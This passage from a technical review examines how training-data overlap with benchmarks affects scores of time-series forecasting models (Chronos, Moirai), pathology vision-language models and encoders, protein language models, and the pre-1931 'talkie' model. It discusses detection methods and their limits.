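However, this experiment can't separate knowledge of this particular crash from knowledge of crashes in general. The shorter index data began in 2015, so it contained no comparable collapse. Part of the 12% improvement may therefore be transfer, which would also help in the next crash. Training a third model on the crash of 2008 could have shown how much of it was transfer. All ten runs tested the same event, so they don't show how large the effect would be in other crashes.

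### Matching the records day by day

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) studied the models Amazon released rather than training small substitutes. Chronos's published training files include daily precipitation from the U.S. Historical Climatology Network, a set of gauges chosen for their long, reliable records. Other gauges report to the same national archive but don't appear in the files.

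The researchers cut the records into 576-day windows. Chronos received the first 512 days of each window and had to forecast the remaining 64. For the exposed group, the researchers chose 300 windows from 2010 to 2014.

Yang and colleagues compared every window with the training files day by day, because a dataset's name in a list of sources doesn't prove that the training data included a particular part of it. The archive records rain in tenths of a millimetre, while the files use hundredths of an inch. After conversion, 299 windows matched exactly on all 576 days. The researchers excluded the remaining window because the files lacked one of its days. The exact matches prove that the 299 windows were in the published files, but not that Chronos trained on them, because the training program drew random samples from the files.

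The comparison group is 300 windows from other gauges in the same years. Half of these gauges were within 39 km of a gauge in the training data. Yang and colleagues found no sign of the comparison gauges' records in the listed training datasets, but couldn't verify this as strictly as the matches.

The neighbouring gauges are still subject to indirect leakage. The same storms often passed over exposed gauges, and the typical correlation with nearby exposed records was 0.63. Chronos also trained on ERA5, a coarse-grid reconstruction of past weather. The comparison therefore measures only what a gauge's own record added to the information about the same weather already in the training data.

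### Why newer rain was a poor control

Rain that fell after Amazon built Chronos can't have been in its training data, so it could be a better control. Yang and colleagues collected 1,055 windows beginning in June 2024 or later from the same pool of neighbouring gauges. Before using any model, they checked whether simple properties of the records, such as the share of dry days, could distinguish the groups. They ruled out a comparison if any single property distinguished the groups with an AUROC above 0.60.

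The exposed and neighbouring gauges passed this check with an AUROC of 0.535. The newer windows narrowly failed against both groups, at 0.602 and 0.607. Chronos's results confirmed the problem. The newer windows were easier for the 46-million-parameter version to forecast than the older ones from neighbouring gauges, although it had trained on neither. This difference was about twice as large as the one between exposed and neighbouring gauges. A comparison with newer rain would therefore have mostly measured how the records differed between the two periods.

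This complicates Meyer and colleagues' recommendation that benchmarks use only data recorded after every compared model was trained. This is good advice for ranking models, because they are all tested on the same new data. But the difference between a model's scores on old and new data doesn't show how much exposure raised the old score.

### The exposed records were harder

The usual measures of forecasting accuracy hardly worked on this data. About 73% of days were dry, so the median of Chronos's sampled forecasts was zero on most days, whatever the size of the model. On at least 97% of windows, the smallest model and any larger one had exactly the same mean absolute scaled error, a standard measure. Yang and colleagues therefore used the loss that Chronos was trained to minimise:

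loss = −(sum of log *p*(correct token) over the 64 forecast days and an end marker)

Chronos had a higher loss on exposed windows than on neighbouring ones, so the exposed records were harder to forecast. In the 46-million-parameter model, the average loss was 139.7 on exposed windows and 134.7 on neighbouring ones, and the other three model sizes showed the same pattern. If training on a record had helped, the loss should have been lower on the exposed windows.

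The selection of gauges for the climate network may have favoured places where rain is harder to predict. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues calculated a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any model:

difficulty = average daily rain in the 64 forecast days / average day-to-day change in the previous 512 days

A window with 3 mm of rain a day in the forecast period and a typical earlier change of 5 mm would have a difficulty of 0.6. They then fitted this equation to the windows:

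loss = *α* + *β* × exposed + *γ* × difficulty + error

Here "exposed" is 1 for a window in the training files and 0 for a neighbouring one. The coefficient *β* is the estimated difference in loss between an exposed window and a neighbouring one of equal difficulty. For the 46-million-parameter model, *β* was 3.15, compared with a difference of 5.03 before adjusting for difficulty. Difficulty explained part of the gap, but the exposed windows still had higher loss.

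To see how large a hidden advantage could be, the researchers recalculated *β* on 10,000 random resamples of the gauges, which gave a 95% interval from −6.46 to 12.89. The lower end is the most favourable to leakage. Dividing its size, 6.46, by the average loss on neighbouring windows gives an upper limit of 4.8% on the advantage.

| Chronos parameters | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment | 95% interval | Upper limit on advantage |
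|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | +4.52 | +2.59 | −7.11 to 12.46 | 5.2% |
| 46 million | +5.03 | +3.15 | −6.46 to 12.89 | 4.8% |
| 201 million | +4.66 | +2.82 | −6.32 to 12.11 | 4.9% |
| 709 million | +4.39 | +2.57 | −6.33 to 11.69 | 5.0% |

Nearby gauges record the same storms, so they aren't fully independent. When Yang and colleagues resampled whole areas measuring two degrees of latitude by two degrees of longitude, the limits rose to between 5.2% and 5.7%. For the 46-million-parameter model, an advantage of 4.8% would mean it assigned about 10% more probability per day to the observed values.

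The limit depends on the adjustment for difficulty being right. Difficulty explained only 19% of the variation in loss, so other differences between the gauges could be hiding an advantage. Three other measures of difficulty gave lower limits, from 0.8% to 3.3%, which is reassuring, but all of them would miss a difference unrelated to the amount or variability of rain.

### Five models that had not trained on the gauges

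Yang and colleagues also tested five models whose published lists of training data contain no sign of these gauges: two sizes of Salesforce's Moirai, two versions of Google's TimesFM, and Lag-Llama, another open forecasting model. If the exposed gauges were harder to forecast only because of their rainfall, these controls should also forecast them less accurately.

Because each model's loss has its own scale, the researchers divided every gap by the standard deviation of that model's losses. The average Chronos gap was 0.026 standard deviations smaller than the average control gap. For the 46-million-parameter model, this corresponds to a 1.2% advantage, with an interval from a 5.8% advantage to a 3.3% disadvantage. The estimate leans slightly toward leakage, but it could easily be due to chance.

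This approach needs no measure of difficulty, so the agreement between its 5.8% limit and the earlier ones is useful. However, the controls are different models, not copies of Chronos trained without the gauges, so they may respond differently to difficult rainfall. For example, difficulty explained 71% of the variation in loss for TimesFM but at most 21% for the other models. The evidence that the controls weren't exposed to the gauges also comes from published lists, which could be incomplete.

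### Planting copies in the training data

To find out how much exposure produces a measurable effect, Yang and colleagues continued training six models on a small corpus of rain records. The corpus contained 8,000 background windows and repeated versions of 180 planted windows, none from the gauges in the earlier comparison.

The corpus contained exact copies of some windows. For others, it contained near-copies with a correlation of 0.99, or blends in which the planted window had a weight of 30% to 70%. Each window had 1 to 32 copies or variants, and the models trained on the corpus ten times, so a window with two exact copies had 20 exposures.

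Further training improves forecasts of rain in general, so the researchers compared each planted window's improvement with that of 400 windows they hadn't planted. They counted an effect as detectable if at least four of ten planted windows improved more than 95% of the unplanted ones did, or if the average improvement was significantly larger. The table shows the smallest number of exposures that met either test:

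| Model | Exact copies | Near-copies | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million | 20 | none | none |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 | none | none |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | none | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai small | none | none | none |

This experiment started at ten exposures. In a second run that tested fewer exposures, exact copies became detectable after 8 in the larger Chronos model and 9 in TimesFM 1.0. The thresholds for exact copies ranged from 8 to 80 exposures, except in Moirai, which showed no effect even at 320.

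TimesFM was the only family with consistent evidence of learning from both near-copies and blends. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because its training rewards accurate forecasts of the values themselves, which a near-copy could help it reproduce, but they didn't test this. To check whether Moirai's lower learning rate or its way of scoring forecasts explained its lack of response, they tried a higher rate and TimesFM's scoring method, but still found no response. They couldn't train the larger Moirai stably, so its response to planted copies is unknown.

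Chronos probably had far fewer exposures to the real gauge records. Its training program drew random stretches from the files, often after blending them with other series. From the published settings, Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of a gauge's record appeared in about 1.2 unblended stretches and about 6 blended ones. A particular 576-day window had about a 1 in 551 chance of appearing in exactly the same form as in the planting experiment.

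This would explain why exposure had so little effect on the real gauges. After a single planted exposure, only one of ten windows stood out in the larger Chronos model and none did in TimesFM 1.0. But ten windows are too few to rule out a weak effect, and as noted above, even one copy of a test improved language models' predictions of its text.

The planting experiment also made memorisation unusually easy, because planted material was 19% of the corpus, the models trained on it ten times, and no other training followed. Real pre-training would probably need more exposures to produce the same effect, but the experiment can't show how many more.

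### Why the detectors found nothing

Yang and colleagues also tried four membership inference scores, all based on the model's loss. On the real gauges, the scores had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The same methods worked almost perfectly on exact copies with 320 exposures. These are the results for the 46-million-parameter Chronos model:

| Score | Real gauges | 20 planted exposures | 320 planted exposures |
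|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Loss adjusted for difficulty | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Loss compared with a reference model | 0.49 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The success at 320 exposures shows that the scores can detect heavy memorisation, but they may not detect the much lighter exposure of the real gauges. After 20 exposures, comparing the model before and after training already showed memorisation, yet three of the four scores were still close to guessing.

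The score that used a reference model did better in the planting experiment, where the reference was the same Chronos model before the extra training. It lacked that advantage on the real gauges, where the reference was Moirai small, because nobody has a version of Chronos from before it trained on them. The detectors' failure on the real gauges is therefore weak evidence that Chronos memorised nothing, and the upper limit is more informative.

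*TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) briefly fine-tunes a model on a dataset and measures how much its loss falls relative to how far its parameters move. Fast improvement with little movement suggests earlier exposure. The method does not rely on a low loss, because a smooth seasonal series can produce one without exposure, as plain prose can for a language model. Unexposed reference models help correct for easy datasets.

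Across six forecasting models, the method's average accuracy on exposed and unexposed datasets was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. On newer datasets that the models couldn't have trained on, it raised a false alarm in less than 3% of cases. Li and colleagues set the threshold to avoid false alarms, which also makes the method miss real exposure, so the low false alarm rate doesn't make it a good detector.

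Yang and colleagues tried one part of this method, measuring how far the parameters move. The parameters had to move much less for exact copies with 320 exposures than for unplanted windows, but slightly more for the real gauges that were in the training data than for those that were not.

### Retraining Moirai without the benchmark

The effect was much larger in an earlier experiment than for the rain gauges. In *GIFT-Eval*, Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 23 datasets and a training corpus that didn't overlap with it. They retrained Moirai on this corpus and compared it with the public version, whose training data overlapped with the benchmark.

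The table shows the errors on traffic readings taken every five minutes in Seattle. An error of 1 equals that of a simple forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same time the previous day.

| Moirai size and training data | Short forecast | Medium forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, leaking | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Small, retrained | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
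| Base, leaking | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Base, retrained | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Large, leaking | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Large, retrained | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The leaking version did better on most, but not all, of the affected datasets. On daily readings from M_DENSE, another traffic dataset, the base model's error was 0.78 with leakage and 0.55 without it.

Meyer and colleagues averaged the results for the datasets with all three forecast lengths and found that leakage lowered the error by 4 percentage points in the small model, 13 in the base model and 34 in the large one. They concluded that larger models benefit more from leakage.

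The large model's figure is less reliable than it looks. Some of the published results for hourly Seattle traffic are identical to those for hourly M_DENSE traffic, evidently because of a copying error, and the averages include both. The retrained large model also had an error of 1.69 on long forecasts for hourly M_DENSE, far worse than the simple forecast, which suggests that something besides the missing exposure went wrong. Without the M_DENSE figures and their copies, the large model's average advantage falls to 16 points, the same as the base model's, and the small model's is 5 points.

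A gap of 16 points is still much larger than the limit for the rain gauges, but the two studies measured different things. Aksu and colleagues replaced the whole training corpus, so the models differed in more than their exposure to the benchmark. Meyer and colleagues describe the overlap as exposure to the test data, while Yang and colleagues describe the removed material as the benchmark's training splits, the earlier parts of the same series.

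If the overlap consisted mainly of earlier data, much of the gain could come from domain exposure. Traffic follows daily and weekly routines, so earlier readings from a road can help a model forecast later ones. Records from other sensors in the same city could help too. In the rain study, both groups benefited from related records, so most of this gain would have cancelled out when the groups were compared.

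The Moirai comparison fits the planting experiment better than it first appears. Moirai small showed no memorisation of planted copies and gained little from leakage in the benchmark. The large gains came from the bigger versions, which the planting experiment didn't cover.

Exposure also has to be checked separately for each test. *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) excludes TimesFM 1.0 and Lag-Llama from its GIFT-Eval comparison because leakage is declared in their leaderboard entries. Both could still serve as unexposed controls for the rain gauges.

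### What the limit leaves out

The limit of 5 to 6% doesn't include the benefit of general familiarity with American weather. Chronos could have learned typical patterns of rain from thousands of training records and used them on both groups of gauges. The comparison also leaves out most of the benefit of indirect leakage, because the neighbouring gauges recorded many of the same storms. Chronos might forecast rain less accurately in a country or period missing from its training data, but this study couldn't measure by how much.

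The limit also does not show that the advantage was zero, because an advantage of 1% or 2% is quite compatible with the results. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 11.5%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The upper limit is below 11.5% only because the observed gap went in the opposite direction. A true advantage of 6% would usually have gone undetected, but it would rarely have produced a gap so far in that direction.

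The method is also hard to repeat. The training corpus must contain an identifiable part of a larger archive and leave out comparable records from the same period, and researchers must be able to match the files value by value. Yang and colleagues considered two other datasets in Chronos's training data, on electricity use and global weather, but neither met these conditions. They couldn't reproduce the training files' version of the electricity data from the original archive.

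## Pathology and protein models: test patients and sequences in the training data

Yang and colleagues had to convert units and compare 576 days one by one to find rain records in Chronos's training files. Medical archives can make such checks easier because they give each patient a code that auditors can look for in both the training and test data. For protein models, nearly every known sequence is in the training data, and researchers disagree about whether that matters.

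### Patient codes and hospital codes

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue. A scanner can turn a glass slide into an image with billions of pixels. Pathology vision-language models answer questions about these images, such as whether a tumour contains dead tissue. Much of their training data and many of the benchmarks come from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of slides with matching medical reports.

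Every TCGA slide has a code such as TCGA-BH-A0BS-01Z-00-DX1. "BH" stands for the hospital or other institution that supplied the tissue, "A0BS" for the patient, and the rest for the particular slice. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, used these codes to compare eight training sets with four TCGA benchmarks. For each pair they calculated:

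patient overlap = test patients who are also in the training set / all test patients

Hospital overlap is the same calculation with hospitals. Two of the training sets contained most of the patients in every benchmark:

| Benchmark | Patients also in WSI-Bench's training set | Patients also in PathGen-1.6M |
|---|---|---|
| SlideBench (questions) | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| SlideBench (captions) | 90.2% | 94.1% |
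| WSI-VQA | 100% | 90.7% |
| WSI-Bench | 83.1% | 70.8% |

WSI-Bench's developers supplied both its training set and its test, yet 83.1% of the test patients are in both.

If a patient appears in both the training and test data, a model could learn the patient's diagnosis in training and recall it in the test. This could happen even when the test uses another slice or asks a different question, because these training sets pair slides with text about the patient, often questions and answers based on the medical report.

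Removing shared patients still leaves shared hospitals:

| Training set | Benchmark | Shared patients | Shared hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-VQA's training set | WSI-VQA | 0% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction++ | SlideBench (questions) | 0% | 85.5% |
| SlideInstruction++ | WSI-VQA | 66.3% | 94.7% |
| SlideInstruction+ | SlideBench (questions) | 0% | 11.0% |

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and a model can use these differences as a shortcut. If one hospital supplied mostly malignant samples and another mostly benign ones, the shade of the stain would predict the diagnosis. The shortcut would still work in a test on new patients from those two hospitals but would fail at a third.

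Whether such a gain counts as leakage depends on where people will use the model. A hospital that contributed to the training data could benefit from a model adapted to its own scanner. But a benchmark drawn entirely from hospitals that contributed training data doesn't show how well the model will work elsewhere.

### Traces in the image encoders

A whole slide is too large to process while training the language model, so developers first run it through an image encoder, which turns it into an embedding. The encoder stays fixed from then on. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the embeddings of two encoders, CONCH and TITAN, reveal which patient or hospital a slide came from.

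TITAN's embeddings of slides from different hospitals had an average cosine similarity of 0.233. The average was 0.506 higher for different patients at the same hospital and 0.669 higher for slides from the same patient. CONCH showed the same order with smaller differences. A simple classifier trained on TITAN's embeddings picked the right patient for 20.3% of slides, 65 times the chance rate, and identified hospitals with an AUROC of 0.980.

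This isn't evidence that either encoder trained on these slides, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as detectable memorisation. Two slices of one tumour look alike, so any good encoder should give them similar embeddings. Hospitals also contributed different mixes of cancers to TCGA, so slides from one hospital may be similar because they show the same disease. The researchers apparently didn't keep each patient's slides on the same side of the train/test split for the hospital classifier, so it could have identified some hospitals by recognising their patients.

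Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 pathology encoders and, for comparison, DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs and never on pathology. On lymph-node images from two hospitals, they could predict which hospital an image came from with 91.2% accuracy using DINOv2-B's embeddings, compared with 50% for guessing. With the pathology encoders' embeddings, accuracy was 91% to 100%.

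Zhang and colleagues suggest that auditors could treat recoverable patient or hospital identity as a sign of contamination when an encoder's training data is secret. By that standard, DINOv2-B would look contaminated too. Recoverable identity does show that a model built on the embeddings has the information it would need to use a shortcut.

### How much the overlap raised scores

Earlier work on simpler image classifiers gives reason to expect a large effect. Bussola and colleagues (2021), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that scores rose by up to 41 points when the training and validation data both contained pieces of the same patient's slides.

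To measure the effect in a current model, Zhang and colleagues ran WSI-LLaVA, which had trained on WSI-Bench's training set, on SlideBench. They compared its accuracy on exposed and clean items, where clean means that neither the patient nor the hospital was in the training set. The number of items is in brackets:

| Subset | Exposed | Clean | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy questions | 71.8% (78) | 64.3% (14) | 7.5 |
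| Uterine cancer | 67.4% (190) | 61.1% (36) | 6.3 |
| Uterine and colon cancer | 65.9% (325) | 62.1% (58) | 3.8 |
| Diagnosis questions | 64.8% (233) | 61.4% (44) | 3.4 |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gap is imprecise, but they treat the four subsets as independent and the gap's consistency across them as a reliable signal. The subsets are not independent, because the third row includes the uterine cancers. The clean diagnosis and microscopy questions also total 58, with 36 correct answers, and both numbers match the third row, so the table probably shows the same 58 clean questions divided in two ways.

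With so few questions, chance matters a great deal. The largest gap rests on a score of 9 correct answers out of 14, and one more correct answer would have almost closed it. For the two cancers together, the margin of error is about ±14 points. Subtracting the uterine cases from the combined row leaves only the colon cancers, where the model scored about 64% on both exposed and clean items.

The comparison also has the same weakness as the GPT-3 audit, since the clean slides could be harder. They come from other hospitals, so even a real gap could be due to shared patients, shared hospitals or differences in the slides.

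Zhang and colleagues also point out that the highest published scores occur on heavily exposed benchmarks. For SlideBench's questions, the pattern is weak:

| Model | Published accuracy | Shared patients |
|---|---|---|
| MLLM-HWSI | 89.6% | 92.3% |
| WSI-LLaVA | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| SlideChat | 81.2% | 0% |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 46.5% | 94.3% |
| Quilt-LLaVA | 40.2% | none detected |
| WSI-VQA | 27.6% | 10.4% |

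The audit proves that training and test patients overlap, but its evidence that the overlap raised scores is much weaker. SlideChat shared no patients with the test and scored within two points of WSI-LLaVA, while PathGen-LLaVA shared the most and scored below 50%.

One reason for a small effect could be that the models hardly use the slides. A follow-up, *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 models on whether cancer had spread to a lymph node. Each model was shown a blank image, the whole slide or only the part an expert had marked as diseased. Most models gave the same answers in all three conditions.

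A model that ignores the slide can't recognise a patient from it, but general medical knowledge or exposure to the wording of the questions could still help it answer. On CleanSlide, the group's new benchmark, a language model without images answered 41% of four-option questions correctly. The best published pathology model gained only 2.81% from the slides on the paper's measure, even though the slides came from TCGA, which many pathology models had trained on.

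CleanSlide divides TCGA into training and test parts that share no patients or hospitals. This makes it a clean test for a model trained only on the training part, but not for a public model that has already trained on the rest of TCGA.

### Exposed encoders and easy slides

Zhang and colleagues audited only the later training on questions and answers, because most encoders' training data isn't public in enough detail to match patients. Grisi and colleagues recorded which archives each encoder's developers had named, which allowed a rough check of whether encoders trained on TCGA do better on TCGA slides.

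Their measure compares two kinds of neighbour. For each piece of a slide, they found the five most similar pieces that showed the same tissue type but came from another hospital, and the five most similar that showed another tissue type but came from the same hospital. Then:

*r* = average distance to the same-hospital neighbours / average distance to the same-tissue neighbours

A ratio above 1 means that tissue type matters more than hospital in the embedding, which is what a pathologist would want.

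Midnight-12k, an encoder trained only on TCGA, did unusually well on one TCGA test, so Grisi and colleagues looked for signs of exposure. They used oesophagus slides from four sources, including TCGA. Midnight-12k's typical ratio was about 10 on the TCGA slides and about 4 on the other three sources. On its own, this 2.5-fold gain looks like strong evidence that exposure helped.

The other encoders make it less convincing:

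| Encoder | Training data | Gain on TCGA slides |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | TCGA only | 2.50-fold |
| Virchow | one hospital's private archive | 1.45-fold |
| Phikon | TCGA only | 1.35-fold |
| CONCH | scientific articles and teaching material | 1.24-fold |
| DINOv2-B | ordinary photographs | 1.21-fold |
| Median of 9 encoders with TCGA data | | 1.36-fold |
| Median of 11 pathology encoders without it | | 1.26-fold |

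DINOv2-B works as an unexposed control, like the forecasting models that had not trained on the rain gauges. Its gain suggests that the TCGA slides were easier on this measure for any encoder, perhaps because they were more uniform, so some of Midnight-12k's gain is probably unrelated to exposure.

The two medians differ by only about 8%, and the groups overlap. Virchow, whose listed training data includes nothing from TCGA, gained more than Phikon, which was trained only on TCGA. If exposure to TCGA reliably produced a large gain, Phikon should have shown one.

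Midnight-12k still gained about twice as much as DINOv2-B, a difference that easy slides can't explain. Grisi and colleagues conclude that overlap amplified Midnight-12k's advantage rather than creating it, since the model also led on the slides from the other three sources. This is plausible but untested, because nobody has trained Midnight-12k without TCGA. It may have learned more than Phikon from the same archive because it has 1.1 billion parameters to Phikon's 86 million, or because it was trained differently.

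A larger ratio also does not necessarily mean a more accurate diagnosis. In a separate test with four cancer types from TCGA, Midnight-12k had by far the best score for embeddings that reflect tissue more than hospital. But when Grisi and colleagues used the embeddings to identify cancer type, Midnight-12k's accuracy was 88.2%, close to the 87.8% of H-optimus-1, whose listed training data does not include TCGA.

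### Protein sequences without the answers

The encoders had trained on images without diagnoses. The question of whether training on test inputs without the answers counts as leakage also arises for protein models, on a larger scale.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. Protein language models typically learn by predicting hidden letters in collections that include nearly every known sequence. Researchers then use these models' embeddings to train a second, smaller model to predict a property measured in the laboratory, such as the temperature at which the protein loses its shape.

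For this second stage, researchers keep training and test proteins apart. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because proteins with a common ancestor often have similar sequences and similar properties. The usual safeguard is a limit on sequence identity, the share of aligned positions with the same amino acid. For example, MKTAYIAKQR and MKSAFLGRQD match at four of ten positions, so their identity is 40%. A 50% limit would allow one in the training set and the other in the test set, but a 20% limit would not.

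The choice of limit can change a score considerably. In *UDSMProt*, Strodthoff, Wagner and colleagues (2020) trained an early protein language model to sort enzymes into their main classes. The model was 97% accurate with a limit of 50% and 87% accurate with a limit of 40%, although the two datasets also came from different versions of the source database.

Even a strict limit can miss related proteins. Bernhofer and Rost (2022) used a limit of 20% for *TMbed*, a program that finds the parts of a protein that cross a cell membrane. A reviewer still found related proteins in the data, and a second round of filtering removed another 235. *Architectural good practices for reproducible benchmarking in protein machine learning* (2026) lists poorly specified limits as one reason related sequences end up on both sides of a split.

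These limits usually apply only to the second stage. The language model has normally trained on the test sequences as well. Bernhofer and Rost defend this by arguing that the language model never had any information about membranes, so it can't have leaked any. They also argue that nearly all the proteins people will want to analyse over the next few years are already in the pre-training data, so a test on familiar sequences matches how people will use the program.

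The first argument shows only that the model can't have memorised the answers. The model may still produce better embeddings for sequences it has trained on, and that advantage would disappear on new ones. The second argument is stronger, but it holds for labelling proteins in an existing database and not for designing new ones. Bernhofer and Rost acknowledge that they have no data for or against their view.

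TMbed was tested on five proteins whose structures had only just been published. But biologists often know a protein's sequence long before its structure, so the language model may already have seen these sequences in training, and the test doesn't show how TMbed handles sequences that are new to the model.

The defence also fails if the answer is part of the sequence. *Two sequence- and two structure-based ML models have learned different aspects* (2023) compares how well models predict amino acids. Newer language models averaged about 95%, but the researchers were quite certain that these had trained on the test proteins, so they used older versions.

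### Withholding the test sequences

Strodthoff and colleagues looked for this kind of leakage early on. They trained their language model twice, holding back some sequences each time. The model predicted the next amino acid correctly 40.9% of the time when they chose the held-back sequences at random, but 24.4% of the time when they kept related sequences on the same side of the split. Having relatives in the training data helped the model predict a sequence, but the researchers found no measurable difference in how well the two versions predicted the proteins' properties.

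Strodthoff and colleagues also tested an older technique, which describes a protein by the amino acids its relatives have at each position. Researchers usually search a whole database for relatives, including those of the test proteins. The team compared this with searching only the training data, and the difference was never more than one point across six enzyme tests. They write that the restricted search always did slightly worse, but their table shows that it tied on one test and did better on another.

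Later studies found larger effects. In *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining*, Hermann, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) predicted protein melting temperatures and compared the usual way of choosing test proteins with one that avoids proteins similar to the pre-training data. The usual method distorted measured performance by an average of 11.1%.

However, the two methods probably selected different test proteins. A protein unlike anything in a huge database may be unusual in other ways and harder for any model to predict. Some of the 11.1% could therefore reflect difficulty rather than exposure.

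*Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models*, presented in 2026, addresses this problem by changing the pre-training data instead of the test. The researchers built training, validation and test sets with no detectable relatives in common, then pre-trained models that differed only in how much of the test data their pre-training data included. The task was to find domains, which are sections of a protein that recur across many proteins.

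With more overlap, the models found a substantially larger share of the domains in the test set. Their performance on the validation set, which was not part of the overlap, barely changed. So the models had become better at handling the sequences they had trained on, but not at the task in general. This is leakage even though the pre-training data contained no labels, and it is the best evidence against Bernhofer and Rost's first argument.

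The effect of exposure to unlabelled sequences seems to depend on the task. *A flaw in using pretrained protein language models in protein protein interaction* (Szymborski and Emad, 2026) found that pre-training inflated scores for predicting which proteins bind to each other, but the inflation did not necessarily extend to labelling single proteins with keywords. A developer therefore can't assume that exposure is harmless on one task because it made no difference on another.

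### The same data under other names

Many exposure checks begin by comparing dataset names, which can miss shared sources. SlideBench, WSI-VQA and PathGen-1.6M draw on the same patients, but their names don't indicate this. Grisi and colleagues used an oesophagus collection called Tolkach-ESCA, one of whose four sources is TCGA. They also built a prostate benchmark, PCaBiop, from slides in an older collection, PANDA. They tested four models on it, including MOOZY, whose listed training data includes PANDA. Searching that list for "PCaBiop" would have missed the connection.

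Matching dataset names can also be mistaken for exposure. Grisi and colleagues count Prost40M as one of the nine encoders with TCGA data, but its developers used only the prostate part of TCGA, so it had no obvious way of training on the oesophagus slides in the test. Its gain on those slides was 1.36-fold, exactly the median for the exposed group, which is another reason to doubt that exposure explains the median gain.

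The lists of training data are even less informative for models that learn from other models. H0-mini was trained on TCGA slides to imitate H-optimus-0, an encoder trained on a private collection. H0-mini could therefore have learned something from that collection without training on any of its slides.

Matching patient codes is much better than matching names, but it works only if the images keep their codes. Cropping a slide, saving it in another format and renaming the file breaks the link to the patient. Large collections of pathology images from the web, such as Quilt-1M, have no patient codes, so the table above lists "none detected" for Quilt-LLaVA, which trained on Quilt-1M. Because codes can be missing, Zhang and colleagues describe their overlap figures as lower bounds and recommend also searching for matching image content.

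Protein databases have the opposite problem, because one sequence can have many codes. Of the 1,511 recently published structures that Bernhofer and Rost collected, more than 250 involved a single coronavirus protein. An auditor would need to compare the sequences to find this duplication, because the structures would count as different items if only their codes were compared.

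## Talkie: a language model trained only on text from before 1931

Patient codes and sequence comparisons help auditors find test material in an existing corpus. Researchers can instead train a model on a corpus that can't contain the test domain, then test it on that domain. The Tübingen group did this when it retrained CLIP without drawings, but it needed a classifier to find the drawings. Using a cutoff date is simpler in principle and removes far more. Python was released in 1991, so a corpus that really ends in 1930 contains no Python and nothing about digital computers. Giving an existing model a newer test, such as AIME 2025 for Qwen2.5, keeps the test items out of the training data, but not the many similar problems published earlier.

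*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The training data ends with 1930 because American copyright has expired on works published up to then.

For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Talkie did about as well as its twin on language understanding and numeracy but worse on knowledge. Some of the questions would have made no sense in 1930, and leaving them out roughly halved the gap.

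Talkie is weak by current standards. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that talkie scored 55.8% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 77.4%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with about an eighth as many parameters as talkie, scored 50.8%.

### Learning Python from the prompt

Levine and colleagues gave HumanEval, the Python test, to several pairs of vintage and modern models. The two models in each pair had the same architecture, and training compute varied by a factor of roughly a thousand across the pairs. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the beginning of the function the model had to write. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked.

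That is a generous rule. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, then:

chance of solving it at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

If *p* is only 1%, the chance is 63%. The score therefore shows which problems a model can sometimes solve, but is a poor measure of how reliably the model solves them.

The announcement presents the scores only in a chart, whose axis ends at 25%. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

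In the most interesting success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The function numbers the letters from 0 to 25, adds 5 and takes the remainder after division by 26, so "y" (24) becomes "d" (3). The model had to write the decoding function. It correctly repeated the encoding function with a minus sign instead of the plus sign.

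Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copies a function and occasionally changes a character could also produce the minus sign by chance, especially in 100 attempts. Counting how often the model changed the plus sign, compared with how often it changed the 5 or the 26, would help show which explanation is right.

If the skill is real, it is a clear case of transfer. People wrote about ciphers long before 1931, and arithmetic books explained that subtraction undoes addition. The model would have combined such knowledge with a notation that appeared only in the prompt. This would mean that some programming ability can come from text that contains no programs. The experiment doesn't show how much of a modern model's programming ability comes from such text, and the simplicity of the correct programs suggests that it may be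 very little.

### What the gap to the twin measures

The gap between the vintage and modern models does not isolate the effect of exposure to programming. FineWeb includes code, but the two corpora also differ in almost everything else. The same problem arose when Aksu and colleagues retrained Moirai.

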